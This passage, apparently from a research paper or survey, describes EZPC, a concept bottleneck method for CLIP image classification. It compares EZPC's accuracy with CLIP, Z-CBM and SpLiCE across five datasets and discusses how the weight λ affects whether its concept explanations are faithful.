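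The rows of W_c start as the text embeddings of label-free CBM's concept phrases. Training then balances two losses. One keeps the rows close to these embeddings, and the other, weighted by λ, makes the predicted probabilities match CLIP's. Neither loss needs image labels, but training uses images from 80% of the classes. The other 20% are held out to test whether the model works for new classes.

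The table gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on the new classes, with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. This mean is high only if both accuracies are high. Z-CBM and SpLiCE are earlier methods that rebuild each CLIP embedding from concept vectors.

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 38.9% |
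| CUB | 47.4% | 46.5% | 18.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 48.1% | 46.2% | 30.0% |
| Places365 | 36.2% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 28.2% |

EZPC's accuracy is within about one point of CLIP's except on ImageNet, where it is five points lower. EZPC is also faster than SpLiCE, which solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. But its explanations are longer, because its class scores add up contributions from thousands of concepts, while SpLiCE describes an image with only a few.

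As with the design of Sammani and colleagues, accuracy is a poor measure of whether EZPC's concepts are right, because the class score reduces to CLIP's own zero-shot score if W_cᵀW_c is the identity matrix. The second loss trains the model to behave as if it were. On ImageNet100, raising λ from 0.01 to 10 increased accuracy on the new classes from 50.8% to 85.9%, about the same as CLIP's 85.5%. Ozdemir and colleagues found that the concepts matched the images at λ = 1, but that unrelated concepts appeared in the explanations at λ = 100.
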